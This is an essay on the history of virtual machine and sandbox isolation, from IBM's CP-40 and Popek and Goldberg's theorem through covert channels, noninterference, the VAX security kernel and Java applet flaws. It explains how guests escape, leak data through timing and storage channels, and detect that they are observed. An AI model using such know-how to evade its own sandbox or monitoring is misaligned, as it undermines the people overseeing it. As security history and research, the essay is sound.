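# Why virtual machines and sandboxes fail to isolate, and what that says about a perfect simulation

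## Virtual machines, sandboxes and what isolation promises

A virtual machine is a duplicate of a computer, created and controlled by software, that runs most of its instructions directly on the real processor. One physical computer can run many virtual machines at once, each with its own operating system. Cloud companies rent them to customers who have no reason to trust one another, and people use them to try out programs that may be malicious. Both uses depend on isolation, which means that a program inside a virtual machine must be unable to read or change anything outside it.

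The host is the real machine and the software that controls it. The guest is the operating system and programs that run inside a virtual machine. A hypervisor, called a virtual machine monitor in older literature, is the software that creates virtual machines and controls what they can reach. "Sandbox" is a broader term for any restricted environment for running untrusted programs. A perfect simulation, the hypothetical extreme of the same idea, would carry out its specified rules without error and give its contents no input beyond those rules and a starting state. How far the failures of real virtual machines bear on such a simulation depends on their causes, many of which lie in how processors divide privileges.

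### Kernels and privilege levels

A processor runs some software with more privilege than the rest. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privilege and controls the hardware. Ordinary programs run with less privilege and must make a system call to ask the kernel to open a file or use the network. If an ordinary program issues an instruction reserved for the kernel, the processor blocks it and traps, meaning it automatically transfers control to more privileged software. IBM's System/360 mainframes of the 1960s had two privilege levels. Intel's Pentium had four, known as rings. According to Robin and Irvine (2000), in *Analysis of the Intel Pentium's Ability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine*, the operating system usually runs in ring 0 and applications run in ring 3, the least privileged.

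Isolation can be enforced above the kernel or below it. A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of a system whose kernel they share with other processes. *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* (2025) classes containers and sandboxes as lighter forms of virtualization, which typically control a program's system calls, network interfaces and access to files. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the boundary is between that kernel and the hypervisor. Where the boundary is affects the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. A container's trusted computing base includes the shared kernel, while a virtual machine's depends on the type of hypervisor. A Type I hypervisor runs directly on the hardware. A Type II hypervisor runs as an application on an ordinary operating system, and Robin and Irvine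 point out that flaws in that operating system also undermine the hypervisor.

### IBM's mainframes and the original promise

IBM set up its Cambridge Scientific Center in Massachusetts in 1964 to study time-sharing, the use of one computer by many people at once. A small group there built CP-40, the ancestor of IBM's later virtual machine systems. Creasy, one of its designers, writes in *The Origin of the VM/370 Time-sharing System* that the group wanted one system that could run every program and operating system anyone would write for the new System/360. They chose the machine's own instruction set as the interface. Each user would get what looked like a complete System/360, and a control program called CP would handle all the sharing below that level.

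CP-40 came into operation in 1966 on a single System/360 Model 40, with custom hardware for translating memory addresses. Comeau recalls in *CP/40* that the system met its modest target of 15 users. The project began as a way to measure how software behaved, and security was almost a by-product. Comeau writes that copying the machine's interface also gave a high level of integrity and security, but made it awkward for users to share programs and data. IBM announced the commercial successor, VM/370, on 2 August 1972, and more than 2,500 systems were in operation by 1981.

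Creasy wrote that a virtual machine "cannot be compromised by the operation of any other virtual machine" and that separate machines have no hidden dependencies, because CP specifies and controls every connection between them. This promise appealed to the military, which at the time kept secrets of different grades apart by buying separate computers or clearing one computer between jobs. Rhode (1975), in *Secure Multilevel Virtual Computer Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, proposed giving each grade its own virtual machine on one computer. Rhode also warned against being lulled by the "seemingly complete isolation". A hypervisor resembles an operating system and has about the same weaknesses. It is smaller, so it has fewer errors, but it still has some. However many experts fail to break in, the next one may succeed.

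### Trap and emulate

A virtual machine system needs three levels of privilege, for the hypervisor, the guest's kernel and the guest's applications, but System/360 had only two. The hypervisor, CP, therefore ran guest kernels at the lower level, with the applications. When the processor blocked a privileged instruction from a guest kernel, CP reproduced the instruction's effect. Engineers call this trap and emulate.

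Memory is the clearest example. Programs normally use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using a page table that the kernel maintains. On Intel processors, the control register CR3 holds the location of the current page table. A guest kernel that could set CR3 freely could therefore reach any memory in the machine, including the hypervisor's.

The tutorial *Virtual Machines* (Smith and Uhlig, 2005) describes what happens when a guest kernel writes a new value to CR3. The processor traps before the write takes effect, saves the guest's state and hands control to the hypervisor. The hypervisor records the value in a data structure that belongs to that guest alone. It then creates a new page table in which every entry is invalid, points the real CR3 at that table, and resumes the guest.

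The hypervisor fills in the fresh table as the guest uses memory. The guest's next memory access hits an invalid entry and causes another trap, and the hypervisor looks up the same address in the guest's own table. If that table has no valid entry either, the hypervisor passes a fault to the guest's kernel, as a real machine would. If it has one, the hypervisor copies the entry into the fresh table but substitutes a physical location from the memory it has set aside for this guest. The guest can rearrange its memory as freely as it could on its own computer, without affecting memory outside its share.

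Newer processors do part of this work in hardware. For RISC-V, an open processor design, *"H" Extension for Hypervisor Support, Version 1.0* specifies a second stage of address translation, which turns the guest's "physical" addresses into real ones. A guest can then often change its own tables without a trap. The hypervisor can still force a trap when it needs one. Five EmbedDev's *Hypervisor Extension, Version 1.0* describes a setting that makes any guest access to satp, RISC-V's counterpart of CR3, raise an exception. Designers return to the old method where the hardware lacks support. *Violet* (Kito, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) runs small real-time operating systems that expect RISC-V's highest privilege level, which the hypervisor extension does not virtualize. It runs each system at a lower level, catches the exception whenever the system tries to use a forbidden register, applies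 the operation to a virtual copy of that register, and resumes the system.

### Popek and Goldberg's theorem

In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg worked out a condition under which a processor can support virtual machines of this kind. They required three properties of a hypervisor:

- Equivalence: a program runs as it would on the real machine, with exceptions for timing and for the availability of resources.
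- Resource control: no program can change the resources it has, or use any that the hypervisor has not given it, without the hypervisor's intervention.
- Efficiency: harmless instructions run directly on the processor, with no intervention at all.

The condition turns on sensitive instructions. An instruction is sensitive if it changes the machine's control state, such as the privilege level or the register that determines which memory a program may use, or if its result depends on that state. An instruction is privileged if it traps when issued at the lower level and does not trap at the higher one. The theorem is that, for a conventional computer of the period, a hypervisor with all three properties can be built if every sensitive instruction is privileged. (The condition is sufficient, not necessary. The 32-bit x86 processors failed it, and engineers eventually found ways round.)

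The proof constructs the hypervisor from a dispatcher that receives every trap, an allocator that decides which resources each guest may have, and an interpreter routine for each privileged instruction. The hypervisor controls resources because any instruction that would alter a guest's resources is sensitive and therefore privileged, so it traps and reaches the allocator. It is efficient because unprivileged instructions run directly on the hardware.

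Equivalence takes more work. Let *f* be the function that pairs each state *S* of the real machine with the corresponding state of the machine under a hypervisor. The program and its data are the same, but they sit at a different place in physical memory and the processor is in its lower mode. The claim is that every instruction *i* has a counterpart *i′* such that

*f*(*i*(*S*)) = *i′*(*f*(*S*)).

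The equation means that running the instruction and then moving to the virtual machine gives the same result as moving first and then running the counterpart. If *i* is not sensitive, its result cannot depend on the processor's mode or the program's place in memory. Those are the only things *f* changes, so *i* can serve as its own counterpart. If *i* is sensitive, it traps, and the counterpart is the interpreter routine. Such a routine must exist because the machine has finitely many states, so the routine could, at worst, look up the answer in an enormous table. Since the equation holds for single instructions, it holds by induction for any finite sequence of them.

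The technique has lasted. Castes, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Hypervisor Verification*, report that nearly all processor architectures now support virtual machines and that all major production hypervisors use trap and emulate. But the theorem establishes only that a correct hypervisor is possible on a suitable processor. Whether a particular hypervisor is correct is a separate matter, and Castes and colleagues turned Popek and Goldberg's idea into a way of checking. They compare the hypervisor with a reference machine, an imaginary computer that has only the guest's share of the memory. For every state *s* and privileged instruction *i*, they require

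hyp(*s*, *i*) ≃ hw(*c*, *s*, *i*),

where hyp is the hypervisor's imitation, hw is the processor's official specification in machine-readable form, and *c* is the configuration of the reference machine. A second condition covers the instructions that run directly. If the virtual machine stays in step with the reference machine throughout, the isolation of memory follows, because an access outside the guest's share would trap on the reference machine and so must trap on the virtual one. The group applied the method to Miralis, a hypervisor of only 5,600 lines, and found 21 bugs, among them an exploitable arithmetic error in the calculation of memory ranges. They corrected the bugs and proved memory isolation for the result. Rhode's remark about small hypervisors holds up well.

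### What equivalence leaves out

Popek and Goldberg's formal test of equivalence compares the state in which a program halts on the real machine with the state in which it halts on the virtual one. They left running time out of the comparison because a hypervisor's interventions take time and other virtual machines compete for the same hardware. They also made an exception for the availability of resources, because the hypervisor takes up memory and may have to refuse a request for more.

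These exceptions matter little to someone who wants to keep old software running, but a great deal to someone with secrets. Suppose a calculation takes ten seconds when the host is otherwise idle and twelve when a neighbouring guest is using memory heavily. Both runs give the right answer, and the hypervisor has met the definition, but a program that can time the calculation has learned something about the neighbour. A program can also learn something from whether a request for memory succeeds. Resource control is still intact, because no program has reached a forbidden address, and resource control governs only who may use a resource, not how busy it is.

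Ruling this out requires a stronger property, noninterference, which means that nothing one party does changes anything another party can observe. Creasy's assurance that there are no hidden dependencies between virtual machines is close to a claim of noninterference. The assurance is reasonable for the connections that CP sets up, but it cannot be right for timing, because the machines take turns on one processor.

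Current designs still have this gap. Kito and colleagues write that Violet's memory mapping controls which addresses a guest can reach but does not control interference through shared caches or memory bandwidth. They leave strict isolation of that kind out of scope because no available RISC-V hardware implements the specifications it would need. *The Design and Implementation of a Virtual Firmware Monitor* (Castes, Costa and colleagues, 2025), which describes Miralis at length, excludes attacks that exploit speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before determining whether they are needed.

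### Escape, leakage and detection

It helps to keep apart three things that people lump together as failures of isolation.

An escape occurs when a guest or sandboxed program becomes able to read, change or run things outside its limits. This breaks resource control, so the trusted computing base must have a bug, a hardware fault or a bad configuration. The arithmetic error in Miralis was the kind of flaw that can lead to an escape.

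Leakage occurs when information crosses the boundary without any such gain in power. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that a program deliberately uses to send information. A side channel is a path through which a program's activity unintentionally reveals information. Leakage can occur while every component works as its designers intended, as in the ten-second calculation, so fixing bugs will not necessarily stop it.

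Detection means that a guest finds out it is running in a virtual machine. This alone gives the guest no control over the host and no information about other guests, but it lets a program behave differently when it may be under observation. *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* argues that no isolation layer can be both absolutely indistinguishable from a real machine and free of overhead, because hardware resources are finite. This result rules out only the combination of the two properties, and it leaves open whether a guest can escape. Popek and Goldberg set weaker requirements, allowing differences in timing and some loss of speed.

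### Direct execution and full interpretation

Both exceptions to equivalence have much to do with efficiency, the requirement that most of the guest's instructions run on the real processor. A designer can drop that requirement. Robin and Irvine order the possibilities from least to most work done in software. On a real machine, the processor executes everything. A hypervisor handles only the occasional trap. A hybrid monitor interprets every privileged instruction in software. A complete software interpreter imitates every instruction, so Popek and Goldberg did not count it as a hypervisor.

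Full interpretation is an established technique. *Survey of virtual machine research* (Goldberg, 1974) describes a programmer who must write software for a computer still under construction and starts by writing a simulator for it on an available machine. Full interpretation can slow execution by a factor of as much as 1,000, according to one reader's notes on the survey.

Creasy points out that a person can either load a program into a computer and run it or work through it step by step using the architecture manual, and that the results should be the same apart from details of timing. In the second case, the person reads the program's instructions on paper, and they never reach a processor. If the program requests the time, it gets whatever the person writes down.

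A software interpreter takes the person's place. It needs no theorem about sensitive instructions, because it handles all instructions alike. It can also supply a clock that advances by a fixed amount per imitated instruction, however long the imitation takes. A hypervisor has some control over the guest's clock too. Smith and Uhlig describe an Intel feature that adds an offset to the processor's time counter whenever a guest reads it. But the guest's instructions still run on the chip at its speed, through caches that other guests may be using.

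An interpreter is still a program running on a real computer. It has errors, and its speed varies with the computer's load. A guest with a network connection could also compare the clock it is given with one outside. A perfect simulation would be an interpreter with no errors and no such connection.

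## 1972 to 1991: the confinement problem and the first high-security virtual machines

In July 1972, a few weeks before IBM announced VM/370, Butler Lampson of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto sent a computing journal a three-page note about a kind of failure that concerns any shared computer, including virtual machines. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) assumed that designers already knew how to stop a program from reading or changing anything it had no right to touch. He was interested in what such a program could still do with the data it was allowed to have.

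The confinement problem is how to stop a borrowed program from leaking the data it is given. Suppose a customer gives confidential figures to a borrowed program that calculates tax. Lampson called such a program the service. It needs the figures to calculate the tax, so no access rule can withhold them. If the tax is wrong, the customer has the answer as evidence and can ask for compensation, but the customer will probably never find out if the figures are passed to the program's owner.

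### Leaks that need no forbidden access

Some leaks are blatant. A service with its own memory can keep the figures until its owner next calls it. It can write them to a file in the owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner reads before the job ends. It can also send a message to another of the owner's programs.

A less obvious way for the service to leak information is through its bill. The owner must get a copy, so the service can encode information in the amount it charges. Restricting the form of bills reduces the leak to a few bits, or a few tens of bits, but does not stop it. If the owner pays for the computer time, the service can encode information in the amount of time it uses.

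File locks can also leak data. Many systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. A service that can only read a file can therefore still send a signal by opening or closing it. A program belonging to the service's owner receives one bit each time it tries to open the file for writing, depending on whether the system allows it. Lampson showed that three such files could carry a steady stream of bits, with one file for the data and two to keep the sender and receiver synchronized.

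In the last example, a service can vary the system load by alternating between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed. Lampson credited this example and the one about file locks to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

Lampson sorted these paths into three classes. Storage channels use anything the operating system maintains, including locks, that one program can change and another can inspect. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry information but can carry more than they should. Covert channels, such as system load, are not meant to carry information. According to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, people now count both storage and timing channels as covert, and call the abuse of a legitimate channel information hiding.

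### Lampson's rules

A confined program must be memoryless, which means it keeps nothing from one call to the next. A memoryless program is confined if it also obeys a rule Lampson called total isolation, which forbids it to call any other program. A call here means any transfer of control that the program causes, including a request to the operating system. Running out of memory or reaching the end of a time slice also counts, because the operating system then takes control. No ordinary program on a shared machine could obey this rule. A program inside a software interpreter comes closer, since all its requests can end at the interpreter, but the interpreter still puts a load on the host.

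The rule of transitivity is more practical. A confined program may call another program if the customer trusts that program or if it is also confined. The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it. Its designers must then find and block every channel, and Lampson admitted that a rigorous way to find them all was unlikely to exist for any system of even moderate complexity.

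Storage channels are fairly easy to close once someone has noticed them. For file locks, the system can make a private copy of the file when another program tries to write to it, so that the writer can't detect that anyone was reading. For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller determines everything the confined program puts into them. Customers would then write their own bills, as they do with purchase orders, where the customer works out the price from published terms and the supplier can refuse the job.

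To mask the load on the system, the customer specifies how busy the program will appear, and the operating system must enforce this by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. Lampson thought this was conceptually simple but might take a lot of computing resources. A customer who could tolerate some leakage might instead limit the channel's capacity, which would take fewer resources, and most later designers did this.

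### Why noise does not close a channel

It is tempting to dismiss system load as a channel because so many other things affect a computer's speed. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the information through reliably however small the program's effect on the system, as long as the effect is not zero. Claude Shannon's theory of communication gives the rate. If each signal is a 0 or a 1, and the receiver misreads a proportion *p* of them at random, the most that each signal can carry is

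*C* = 1 − *H*(*p*) bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

*H*(*p*) measures the uncertainty that errors introduce. With no errors, it is 0 and each signal carries a full bit. If half the signals are wrong, it is 1 and the capacity is zero, because the receiver could do as well by guessing. At error rates between these, some information gets through. If the receiver misreads 45% of the signals, *H*(*p*) is about 0.993 and each signal carries about 0.007 bits.

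But at 1,000 signals a second, the channel carries about 7 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 35 seconds. Even with a very crude code, in which the sender repeats each bit 1,000 times and the receiver goes with the majority, the receiver gets more than 99.9% of the bits right. This code sends one bit a second, so the key takes a little over four minutes.

Programmers found the same thing in practice. A recollection on Multicians, a website about the Multics time-sharing system, describes a colleague who demonstrated a channel that worked through page faults, the traps that occur when a program needs memory the system has moved to disk. The colleague remarked that noise was irrelevant and that processor demand or disk cache loading would work about as well. Noise does lower the rate, as the formula shows, but it cannot lower it to zero unless it drowns out the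 signal completely. The programmer concluded that any dynamically shared resource is a channel, because whether one program has to wait can depend on what another does.

### Virtual time

Removing the receiver's clock might close the channel if noise will not. In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, Lipner (1975) traced the load channel to the perception of time by the service and its author. The remedy was to give each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity. Suppose a program's clock advances by one tick for every thousand instructions it executes. A busy neighbour will make the program take longer in real time, but its clock will show the same readings as on an idle machine, and the program has no other clock that would reveal the delay.

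An interpreter's clock works this way. That is enough in a closed simulation, but a shared computer has many other clocks. The moment when a disk finishes its work or a person types at a terminal depends on the real world. To keep virtual time intact, the system must hide or reschedule every such event. Lipner thought designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones would require unreasonable sacrifices.

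One rule Lipner recommended for storage channels, the high-water mark, gives each new file the classification of the most secret file its creator has read. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, replied within the year that this rule can open a new channel while closing others. A new file's label depends on what the program creating it has read, so anyone who can see the label, or who finds they can no longer access the file, learns something about what the program read.

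### A proved kernel that leaked

The US military wanted one computer to hold secrets at several classification levels, and it had a more formal idea of what a computer should prevent. Between 1972 and 1976, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a research centre that advised the Air Force, turned the rules for documents into a mathematical model. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) explain in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* that the model forbids a program to read anything above its own level, the same rule that applies to people. It also forbids a program to write to an unclassified file while it is reading a secret one.

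The rule against writing down deals with Trojan horses, programs that do a useful job while secretly doing something else. Offices trusted a cleared officer not to copy a secret into an unclassified file, but nobody could trust every program the officer ran. Bell and LaPadula also proved that a system stays secure, in their sense, if it starts in a secure state and every change of state obeys the rules, so a designer has to check only the individual operations. In 1979 Roger Schell, the Air Force officer behind much of this work, told colleagues that a kernel built to such a model would be "penetration-proof".

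Millen worked at MITRE on an experimental kernel for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer, and had just proved "with mathematical exactitude" that it satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model. Then the kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, mentioned in a meeting that a program with a high clearance could signal to one with a low clearance by using up the disk quota, because the second program would notice when its own request for space failed. Millen found this "profoundly disturbing". The flaw was not a result of the kernel being large. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a MITRE kernel for that machine that had only about 1,000 instructions.

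The proof was correct, but the model deals with programs that read and write objects such as files, and it does not count the amount of free disk space as an object. MacKenzie and Pottinger define covert channels as any means of passing information that a formal security model leaves out. Schiller could have added the quota to the model, but the next overlooked resource would have caused the same problem.

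### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave noninterference a formal definition, which does not depend on a list of objects. Call the party with secrets High and the observer Low. Let *w* be any sequence of commands that the two of them give to a system, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with all of High's commands deleted. If view(*w*) is everything Low sees when the system runs *w*, then High does not interfere with Low when

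view(*w*) = view(purge(*w*)) for every possible *w*.

The definition requires that Low see exactly what it would have seen if High had done nothing. The disk quota fails this test because the system refuses Low's request for space when High has filled the disk, but would have granted it if High had done nothing. Nobody has to realize beforehand that free space can carry a message. The definition also applies to each direction separately, so a military system can let High read Low's files while stopping information from flowing from High to Low.

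Nobody can check every possible sequence one by one, so theorists developed unwinding theorems, which reduce the task to conditions on single steps. One specifies what Low can see in each state of the system, then shows that a command from High never changes this view and that the same command from Low, given in two states that look alike to Low, leads to two states that also look alike to Low. Induction then extends the result to sequences of any length, much as it did in Popek and Goldberg's proof of equivalence.

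Millen found the method awkward to use. The result depends on how well the analyst specifies Low's view, and a poor choice produces what researchers called "formal flows", leaks that appear in the analysis but do not exist in the system. The definition also applies to an abstract machine, and it covers timing only if Low can see in that machine when things happen. A designer can prove noninterference for a model with no clock and then build a computer that leaks through its clock. Proofs of isolation since 2009 have had to address this gap too.

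According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, a theoretical analysis in 1976 established that no algorithm can certify the safety of every configuration of every protection system. The problem is equivalent to Turing's halting problem, determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Proofs about particular systems were still possible, and several teams set out to produce them.

### VM/370 and its redesign

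Virtual machines looked like a good place to start, because the hypervisor is small and already sits between users. But VM/370 was not secure enough. In a study that IBM published in 1976, a team set out to break its defences and succeeded. Most of the weaknesses it found involved input and output. On IBM mainframes, a program reads data from a disk by giving the disk hardware a small program to execute. The hypervisor must translate and check each of these small programs, which is much harder than handling a trapped instruction. The team also found that the relative simplicity of VM/370's design was its best protection, which agrees with what Rhode had written a year earlier.

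From 1976 to 1982 the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, rebuilt VM/370 as KVM/370 with funding from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. KVM/370 split up VM/370's control program, CP. A small security kernel had full control of the hardware. Less privileged control programs, one for each security grade, ran above the kernel and did most of CP's remaining work. A guest that subverted its control program would gain power only over other guests of the same grade.

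KVM/370's security measures slowed it to between 10% and 50% of the speed of VM/370, and they did not eliminate covert channels. Its designers could block a channel by giving each guest its own virtual version of a shared resource, but this slowed the system for legitimate users. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote the developers' conclusion that the best they could do was to reduce the channels to "acceptable bandwidths".

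### Digital's VAX security kernel

The most thorough attempt of the period came from Digital Equipment Corporation, which made the VAX computers. Digital wanted A1, the highest security rating the US government awarded. The Defense Department had published its criteria in 1983 in a volume known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. To earn an A1 rating, a manufacturer had to use formal methods and approved software tools to show that the system's specification agreed with a security model.

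Karger, Zurko and colleagues explain in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* why they chose a hypervisor. They had considered a secure kernel with a layer on top that imitated VMS, Digital's main operating system. That layer would have cost about as much to write as VMS itself, and Digital would have had to revise it whenever VMS changed. The processor's interface is simpler and rarely changes. By giving each guest a virtual VAX, the kernel could run VMS and ULTRIX-32, Digital's version of Unix, with few modifications to either.

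The VAX did not meet Popek and Goldberg's condition because several of its sensitive instructions did not trap. One of them, MOVPSL, lets a program read the processor's status, which includes the current privilege level. It would reveal that a guest kernel was not running at the expected level. Page table entries were sensitive too, and ordinary instructions could read and write them. Digital designed its own processors, so it could fix this in the microcode, the low-level program by which a processor carries out its instructions. The engineers added a status bit that shows whether the processor is running a virtual machine. When the bit is set, the instructions that had not trapped either trap to the hypervisor or read the guest's virtual status from a special register.

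The VAX's four privilege levels (kernel, executive, supervisor and user) posed a separate problem, because VMS used all of them and the hypervisor needed the kernel level for itself. That left three levels for a guest built for four. Digital solved this with ring compression, which ran the guest's virtual kernel and executive levels at the real executive level and left its supervisor and user levels where they were. The new register hid the change by showing the guest its virtual level instead of the real one.

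Ring compression removes the hardware barrier between a guest's kernel and code at its executive level. This did little harm in practice, because VMS already allowed programs at the executive level to switch to the kernel level whenever they liked, and ULTRIX-32 did not use the executive level at all. Ring compression did not weaken the hypervisor's own protection, since no guest ever ran at the real kernel level.

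Real VAX devices work through registers in memory, and imitating each access to each register would have been slow. The designers instead had a virtual VAX store its input or output request in an agreed place and issue a single instruction that trapped to the hypervisor. This made the virtual VAX different from any VAX that Digital sold, so each guest operating system needed new device drivers, which took a few engineer-years to write. In Popek and Goldberg's terms, the designers gave up some equivalence for speed and simplicity, which seems sensible when the aim is security.

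They made other choices for simplicity. Each guest had a fixed amount of memory that stayed in place while the guest was active, so the hypervisor needed no machinery for moving memory to and from disk. This also removed one way that heavy memory use by one guest could slow down another. The programmers avoided shared pools of memory inside the kernel to minimize storage channels. They also left out support for running the hypervisor inside one of its own virtual machines, a feature that helps developers but not customers.

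Even so, the kernel came to 48,785 executable statements, most of them in Pascal. The engineers wrote a formal specification in Ina Jo and worked on proofs about it. They did not prove the code itself, and the Orange Book did not require them to. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate that a specialist of the time could verify two to six lines of code a day. At that rate, one specialist would have needed roughly 35 to 110 years to verify the VAX kernel.

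Researchers bitterly disputed whether a proved design was worth much if the code was unproved. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who built an important automatic theorem prover, called the practice a "travesty of mathematical proof", because a correct specification guarantees nothing about a program that fails to follow it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that proofs about code are irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that the quickest benefit comes from finding flaws in the design. Both sides were right about the errors they had in mind. A proof about the design alone can miss errors like the arithmetic one that Castes and colleagues found in Miralis.

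The VAX kernel was usable, which was unusual for a system of this kind. On a typical day, about 40 engineers and managers worked in virtual machines on a single VAX 8800, using them to develop the kernel itself. It ran at 30% to 90% of the speed of the native system, depending on the work. That compares well with KVM/370, and the VAX kernel's advantage is probably larger than it appears, because KVM/370's speed is relative to VM/370, which was already slower than the bare machine.

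### The 100 bits per second guideline

Karger and colleagues could say with some confidence that a user who took over the operating system in one virtual machine would not endanger the others. Ruling out leakage was harder, and the Orange Book did not require it. It gave guidelines for how fast a channel could be before an evaluator should worry. A rate of 100 bits per second counted as high because, as Millen notes, many computer terminals ran at about that speed.

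The comparison makes sense for documents. A program that leaks 100 bits per second needs about 22 hours to send a million characters, and someone may notice in that time. But at that rate a 256-bit encryption key leaks in less than three seconds. Millen gives the example of a 512-bit key, which a channel of only one bit per second would leak in under nine minutes. The tolerable rate therefore depends on the size of the most valuable secret, which good encryption reduces to a short key.

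Millen acknowledges that covert channels are hard to exploit. An attacker must plant a Trojan horse that finds the sensitive data, encodes it and sends it over a long period while a second program listens, and neither program can set off an alarm. For years nobody would say publicly whether anyone had done it. Millen recalls that Bob Morris settled the question by answering "Yes" at a workshop.

### Fuzzy time

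During their work, Digital's engineers found a channel far above the guideline. In some VAX models, several processors reached a common memory over one bus, a shared set of wires. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes how a program on one processor can keep the bus busy or leave it quiet, and a program on another can detect this from the speed of its own memory requests. With a clock accurate to a millisecond, the pair can pass 1,000 bits per second. The two programs break no access rule and need not share any memory.

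Hu (1992) described Digital's answer, fuzzy time, which adds noise to every clock a guest can use. A guest without the official clock could still measure time by when a disk or terminal responded, so the kernel held back all such events and delivered them together at the next tick of a clock that ticked at random intervals. The leak needed a one-millisecond clock, but the fuzzy clock ticked every 20 milliseconds on average. Each processor had its own fuzzy clock, so the sender could not tell when the receiver's would tick.

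Fuzzy time resembles Lipner's virtual time but is much weaker. A guest's clock still roughly follows real time, so the channel stays open, but it is slower because the receiver gets about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. The sender could try to compensate by using more levels of bus traffic than busy and quiet, but this soon becomes hopeless. To send 1,000 bits per second with 50 signals a second, each signal would have to carry 20 bits, and the receiver would have to distinguish about a million levels of traffic.

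Hu stated that fuzzy time brought the channel below ten bits per second. Gray asked where the figure came from and learned that Digital's team had written a sender and a receiver, run them on the real system, and measured the rate. The test was useful, but it showed only that the channel could carry at least as much as the team's programs sent. A cleverer pair of programs might send more. Only a calculation of Shannon's capacity would give an upper bound, and both Hu and Gray found that calculation intractable. Calculating how much could leak in a tenth of a second would require finding the best probability distribution over 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

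Digital reported that fuzzy time took up only 5% to 6% of processor time, but Gray observed that this figure measures throughput and leaves out the time each request and reply spends waiting for a tick. Programs that need accurate time could not use the system at all. The kernel also used so many random numbers that its designers settled for a faster, lower-quality generator, and an attacker who could predict the intervals would undo much of the protection.

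Gray proposed an alternative called probabilistic partitioning, which leaves the clocks accurate and changes the bus. At each tick of a central clock, a random bit determines whether the processors use the bus freely or in a secure mode that closes the channel. Raising the proportion of secure ticks reduces leakage but slows the system, and the trade-off can be calculated exactly. If every tick is secure, nothing leaks through the channel. Processor and kernel designers have since returned to dividing up hardware in this way to counter leaks through shared caches as well as buses.

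In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) called for even deeper changes to the architecture of systems that hold information at several classification levels. They proposed a shared disk server with no covert channels. According to Millen, nobody built it, probably because no sponsor wanted to give up "the comforting cliche that it couldn't be done".

### The end of the VAX project

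Digital cancelled the evaluation of its kernel in 1990, and no customer ever bought the kernel. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) attributes the decision to an insufficient market. The Orange Book's planners had expected manufacturers to rush to build highly secure systems and businesses to buy them. By 1990, it was clear that commercial customers had no use for rules based on military security classifications. Only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had passed an evaluation at any of the upper levels by then.

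Karger and colleagues had foreseen part of this. They decided against imitating VMS partly because maintaining the imitation would cost too much for the "limited market" in A1 systems. Their kernel probably would not have appealed to many other customers. Customers were connecting their computers to one another, but the kernel did not support fast networks, and guests could reach a network only through terminal lines. An administrator with the right privilege could also switch off the defences against covert channels.

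The engineering did not cause the cancellation, and it is still of interest. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012), written two decades later, draws lessons from the project about access control, layering, keeping a hypervisor small and verifying that it is secure. The developers also planned to let virtual machines share memory, with fuzzy time applied to every read, but this feature was still at the planning stage when the project ended.

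## Since 1995: sandboxes and containers that share a kernel or a process

Five years after Digital gave up on its VAX security kernel, the web created demand for a much lighter kind of isolation. In 1995 Sun Microsystems released Java, a programming language whose small programs, called applets, could be embedded in web pages. A visitor's browser downloaded an applet and ran it immediately, no matter who had written it. Starting a virtual machine for every page was impractical on the computers of the time, so the applet ran inside the browser's process, and the browser relied on the Java language to confine it.

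### Java applets

A Java compiler translates a program into bytecode, the instructions of an imaginary computer called the Java virtual machine. Despite its name, this is a language sandbox, not a virtual machine of the kind IBM built. Its boundary is type safety, the rule that a program may use each object only as the kind of thing it is. A program that could use a number as a memory address could read or change anything in the browser's process, so a component called the verifier checks the bytecode before it runs. Another component, the security manager, controls which files and network connections an applet may open.

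In *Java Security* (1996), Dean, Felten and Wallach examined HotJava and Netscape, two browsers that ran applets, and found a significant number of flaws. Some were coding errors, and others came from unintended interactions between browser features or from differences between the Java language and its bytecode.

One flaw involved class loaders, which find the code for a named class of objects. The book *Securing Java* explains that a malicious class loader could supply a different class each time it was asked for the same name. The verifier would approve an operation on one class, and the program would then perform it on an object of the other. Java prohibited applets from creating class loaders, but an error in the verifier let them do it anyway.

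Correcting the verifier closed that route for applets but didn't fix the inconsistency between class loaders. Saraswat's *Java is not type-safe* (1997) described how class loaders could still break type safety. Later versions of Java check that a shared name refers to the same class in different loaders. The gap was in the rules themselves, so better coding would not have been enough to close it. A perfect simulation would likewise preserve any mistake in its specified rules.

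Browsers eventually dropped applets, and OpenJDK's *JDK 26 Release Notes* record the removal of the last programming interface for them.

### Native Client and WebAssembly

Google's Native Client, which Yee, Sehr and colleagues described in *Native Client* (2009), let a web page supply machine code that ran directly on the processor. The boundary was a checker that scanned the code before it ran and rejected any program containing a system call or other forbidden instruction.

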